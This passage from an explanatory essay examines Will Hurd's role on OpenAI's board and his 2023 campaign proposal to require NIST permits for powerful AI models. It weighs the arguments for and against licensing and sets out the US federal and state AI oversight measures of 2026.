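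It is far from certain that Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would all have sided with Altman. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman. The five must include Hurd, but Mowshowitz gives no evidence about him in particular. Hoffman had supported the company's commercial side. Zilis's position is less clear, since she liked Altman but had already raised concerns about his candour. Hurd had praised the company when he joined, but most new directors do, so this is weak evidence that he would have backed Altman.

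Sutskever's 2025 testimony is the strongest evidence that the departures mattered. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A run of departures made it feasible. On a larger board he might never have raised the idea, and the four might never have agreed on anything. An extra director could also have heard about the plan and talked one of the four out of it, which would have defeated it on a board of seven.

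Hurd could also have broken a tie over new appointments. But for about ten weeks after Zilis left, the board had seven members including him, an odd number that made a deadlock less likely, and it still appointed nobody. Loeber's suggestion is plausible as a claim about how the board would have behaved, but wrong if it means that one more vote against would have been enough.

Hurd called the episode a "governance debacle". He wrote that people still did not really know why the board had acted, and he did not say whether Altman deserved to go. He asked whether four people should be able to run a $90 billion company into the ground, and whether OpenAI's structure was too complicated. The first question conflicts with his former role, because OpenAI gave its directors the power to put the mission ahead of the company's value, and Hurd had shared that power until less than six months earlier.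 His objection is stronger as a criticism of how the four used that power, since they moved quickly and explained very little. He argued that the governance of such a powerful technology could not be left to "the whims of a few people", and called for outside rules, including permits for powerful models.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the for-profit company. As of 2026, a Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's directors oversees safety and can stop a model's release.

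## The 2023 campaign plan for AI permits

Hurd ran for the Republican presidential nomination from 22 June to 9 October 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Will Hurd presidential campaign, 2024*. He polled below 1 percent nationally for most of that time and did not qualify for a debate.

### From the blog to the campaign trail

In *What Does AI Stand For?*, a beginner's guide on his website dated 24 January, Hurd (2023) asked for officials who understand technology, a law giving people ownership of their data, confirmation that AI tools must obey existing law, and early teaching of coding and data science. He was still on OpenAI's board and had probably seen GPT-4 by then, but he did not ask for permits. The page is imperfect evidence of what he thought in January 2023, because he revised it as late as January 2024. But he did not add permits then either, even though they had been in his campaign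 plan for months.

At Dartmouth College on 20 July, Hurd told an audience of about 50, "We should be afraid of this," then called AI a tool and compared it to the internet. The Valley News, a local paper, reported that he said AI needed regulation. The Rockefeller Center's *Presidential Hopeful Will Hurd On the Trail at Dartmouth* (2023) adds that he wanted Congress and the president to make developers subject to the rule of law. Neither account mentions permits. When a reporter asked whether voters shared his concern, Hurd replied that his job was to talk about what was important, not what got people worked up on social media.

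The next day he had a town hall at Saint Anselm College in Manchester, according to The American Presidency Project's *Hurd Campaign Press Release* (2023). In some accounts, Hurd compared AI to nuclear fission at a New Hampshire town hall, but a reliable record of the remark is hard to find.

Hurd published his AI plan on 20 September, the first from any Republican candidate. Axios noted that even rivals with technology industry backgrounds, such as Vivek Ramaswamy and Doug Burgum, had avoided specifics. A week later, after he missed the second debate, *Statement by Will Hurd on the Campaign's Next Steps* (Hurd, 2023) listed AI first among the challenges that had made him run. He dropped out 19 days after publishing the plan, so his rivals never had much reason to criticize it in detail.

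### What the plan proposed

Hurd presented the plan as a way to win a "Cold War with China". He opened by claiming that AI threatens 85 million jobs worldwide. He gave no source, but the number matches a 2020 forecast by the World Economic Forum, which also predicted 97 million new jobs.

The section on regulation proposes three measures: legal accountability, payment for creators and permits. On accountability, Hurd wanted no special exemptions for developers whose models break existing law. He explained this best in his 2024 essay, *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, which says that if a bank uses AI, both those who built the tool and those who deploy it must follow banking law. He thought Congress and the courts had been too lenient with social media and with ordinary software, whose makers do not face strict liability (having to pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not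 careless). As evidence of what this leniency cost, he cited a projection that Americans would lose $10.5 trillion to cybercrime in 2025. That figure is a well-known forecast for the whole world, and for the United States alone it would be about a third of the economy.

Hurd also wanted to protect people's names, images and likenesses against deepfakes, and he wanted AI companies to pay creators when AI-generated content draws on their work. In the essay he limited the payments to uses that go beyond fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. This leaves open the main dispute, which is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use. AI companies argue that it is, and if they are right, existing law would not require them to pay creators for it.

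On jobs and schooling, Hurd wanted coding and data analytics to be standard subjects from middle school and AI tutors to be available to people of any age. He also wanted the government to use AI to serve the public more efficiently, a position he had also taken at the 2018 hearings.

For national security, Hurd wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly, share more information with allies and develop ways to measure foreign AI systems. He also called for AI surveillance along "every mile of our border", using technologies including "ones that don't yet exist". The plan has general language about bias and privacy but does not repeat the white paper's call for inspectable algorithms, even for border surveillance.

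### The permit

Hurd's plan devoted two sentences to permits. He wanted to require them for developers of powerful AI models, as for builders of nuclear power plants and parking lots, and wrote that this would ensure "safe, reliable standards". The comparison does little to clarify the proposal, since a nuclear plant needs years of federal review and a parking lot needs routine local approval. Hurd did not say which models count as powerful, who would issue the permits or what test a model would have to pass. Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* described the idea as a permit for large language models to operate in select fields, but the plan contains no such limit.

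Four months later, Hurd added some details missing from the essay. The White House would bring people together to define "really powerful AI", and any organisation would have to apply to NIST before releasing a model that met the definition to the public. He recommended basing the definition mainly on a system's autonomy and decision-making, especially where these affect people's rights, safety or privacy. He also wanted attention paid to systems that handle a lot of personal data and systems that people could easily repurpose for harm.

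This definition would cover the wrong systems. A simple program that cuts off welfare payments could count as powerful because it makes decisions on its own and affects people's rights, while a far more capable chatbot that only answers questions might not. Hurd's proposed border surveillance would process large amounts of personal data, but he did not say whether the government would need permits for its own systems.

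NIST has the technical knowledge for the job, but it writes standards and guidance and does not license products. Giving it that power would almost certainly take an act of Congress, which Hurd did not mention. Writing about a 2026 order by President Trump, the legal website Just Security likewise argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without existing statutory authority or a new law.

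Hurd thought President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was too weak, and summed it up as "if you are doing something interesting in AI let Uncle Sam know". The joke was fair, because the order made developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests but did not require them to get approval. However, the order did define which models it covered by the amount of computing power used to train them, which is a crude measure of danger but one that developers can calculate.

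### A GPT-4-class model under both approaches

Suppose a company is about to start selling the public access to a model as capable as GPT-4. The model can write code, discuss medical symptoms and explain chemistry.

Under the 2018 test, officials start with a risk in a particular use. If a bank uses the model to decide on loans, lending law already applies, and officials would next ask whether bank examiners can detect discrimination by the model. If someone uses it to plan a poisoning, criminal law can punish the poisoner, but no agency checks beforehand whether the model gives useful instructions. Officials would consider a new rule to fill that gap, though Hurd and Kelly wanted wide agreement on a safety standard first. The company can release the model in the meantime.

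OpenAI was in a similar position when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks two months earlier, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* compared the company's safety work with it. The framework was voluntary, so OpenAI could have released the model regardless of how its work compared.

Under the permit, the company would have to wait. It would first have to find out whether its model meets the definition. The clause on repurposing for harm would probably cover the model even if the clause on autonomy did not. NIST would then have to decide what evidence to ask for. A demonstration by the company would not be enough, because GPT-4's early safeguards failed when the volunteer Nathan Labenz tested them. If NIST's own testers found such a failure, they could refuse the permit until the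 company fixed it.

In 2018 Hurd wanted the government to find a gap in existing rules before adding new ones. By 2024 he wanted developers to get government approval before releasing a powerful model, even if nobody had identified a specific harm. He still relied on existing law for most uses of AI and on NIST for standards. In the essay, he changed the plan's "safe, reliable standards" to "safe, reliable and agreed upon standards", but did not say whether permits would have to wait for that agreement.

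The permit would also come late. A nuclear operator needs permission before building a plant, but under Hurd's plan, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without applying. Someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm during testing, before NIST had seen it.

### Export controls

Hurd called for "strict regulations of sensitive AI technology exports" without saying whether he meant chips, finished models or research. Clark had told Hurd's subcommittee in 2018 that export controls do not really apply to AI, but by 2023 the United States was already restricting chip sales to China.

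Clark's answer is stronger for models with published weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Khawam (2026) wrote in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A model that stays on its developer's computers is much easier to control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public.

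Hurd was therefore closer than Clark to what the government later did, but his one sentence on exports was too vague to count as a forecast.

### The arguments over licensing

The main argument for requiring permits is that a release can be hard to undo. Nobody can recall published weights, and even a model that its developer can switch off may do serious damage before anyone notices. Developers know the most about their models but are under pressure to release them before competitors do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) calls for strong oversight, transparent reporting and effective risk management for the most advanced systems. A government can require reports without issuing permits, so the case for permits depends on whether officials also need the power to stop a release.

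Libertarians think that power would do more harm than good, as the title of Reason's *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* suggests. The public tends to blame an agency for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices what it loses when the agency delays a useful one, so officials have a reason to be slow. Limiting permits to the most powerful models would reduce the harm, because only a few releases a year would be affected. The delays would still matter if each review took many months, and Hurd set no deadline for reviews.

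Critics also worry that licensing would protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up cannot. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, co-executive director Amba Kak argued that technology executives can no longer oppose every regulation, so their next best move is to "place yourself in the driver's seat". Kak supports regulating AI but objects to letting companies write the rules.

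While training a leading model remains expensive, any company that can do it can arguably also afford a permit application. If training gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same, smaller companies and university groups will eventually need permits too, so someone would have to keep updating the definition.

Measuring danger is harder still. Just Security contrasted AI with drugs, which scientists can test as compounds with known formulas. A model's behavior depends on further training, how people use it and which other systems it connects to, and experts disagree about the tests for harm. A regulator could require a new review after major changes, but it would have to decide what counts as major. These problems are a good reason to develop better tests, as Clark and Hurd both wanted in 2018, but they do not mean a government should ignore a clear failure.

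Permits may also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Hurd did not discuss this or say how a developer could appeal a refusal.

### Was it OpenAI's idea?

The objection most specific to Hurd is that he had recently been an OpenAI director and was proposing something its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for. On 16 May 2023, Altman called for an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hurd was still on the board and left about two weeks later. The Washington Examiner's *Hurd leaps ahead in 2024 election with proposed plan for 'harnessing' AI* noted the similarity when the plan came out.

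Hurd may well have got the idea of permits from Altman or from discussions at OpenAI, but other people were also proposing licences that year. He also chose NIST, while Altman wanted a new agency. The rest of the plan is better evidence that he was not simply serving OpenAI's interests, since legal liability and payments to creators could both have cost the company a lot of money.

It is unclear whether Hurd had a financial interest in OpenAI. Presidential candidates must disclose their income and investments, but they can get extensions, and Hurd may have dropped out before his final deadline. No disclosure from his campaign seems to be available. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity, which suggests he had no shares, but it is not known whether the company paid him.

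OpenAI has not consistently supported licensing since then. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the company's executives were calling for federal safety rules while a political group partly funded by its president, Brockman, was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions. *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'* (Parks, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company's leaders called for shared safety standards and "evolving limits" on how smart AI can become relative to people. If permits were simply a way to keep out competitors, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for them.

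### Permits in late 2026

The United States has no law requiring a permit for an AI model, but the federal government now has considerable control over when the most powerful models are released. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their leading models. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic that lasted until 1 July.

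On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July, a delay of about two weeks.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). They are right about the effect on OpenAI, which held back a finished product until the government agreed. However, the system has no clear legal basis, and a company that refused such a request might win in court.

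The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner also warned that a president could use secret approvals to reward allies and punish critics, and called on Congress to set clear procedures, require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

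Hurd's proposal would need the same protections. He wanted the White House to define powerful AI, and NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. His permit system would be more predictable than the current one if Congress wrote the criteria into law, but the essay leaves too much to the executive branch to guarantee that.

The 2026 order may make permits more practical because, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted, it provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A mandatory system would need such a benchmark. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of the most advanced open models are Chinese. Hurd's permit would also have been hard to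 enforce against these, because NIST could refuse to approve a Chinese model but could not stop a laboratory in China from publishing it.

States have chosen disclosure over permits. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028. These laws give the public more information than the federal framework does, but they do not require developers to get approval before a release.

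Hurd does not seem to have commented publicly on any of this or said in 2025 or 2026 whether he still supports permits.
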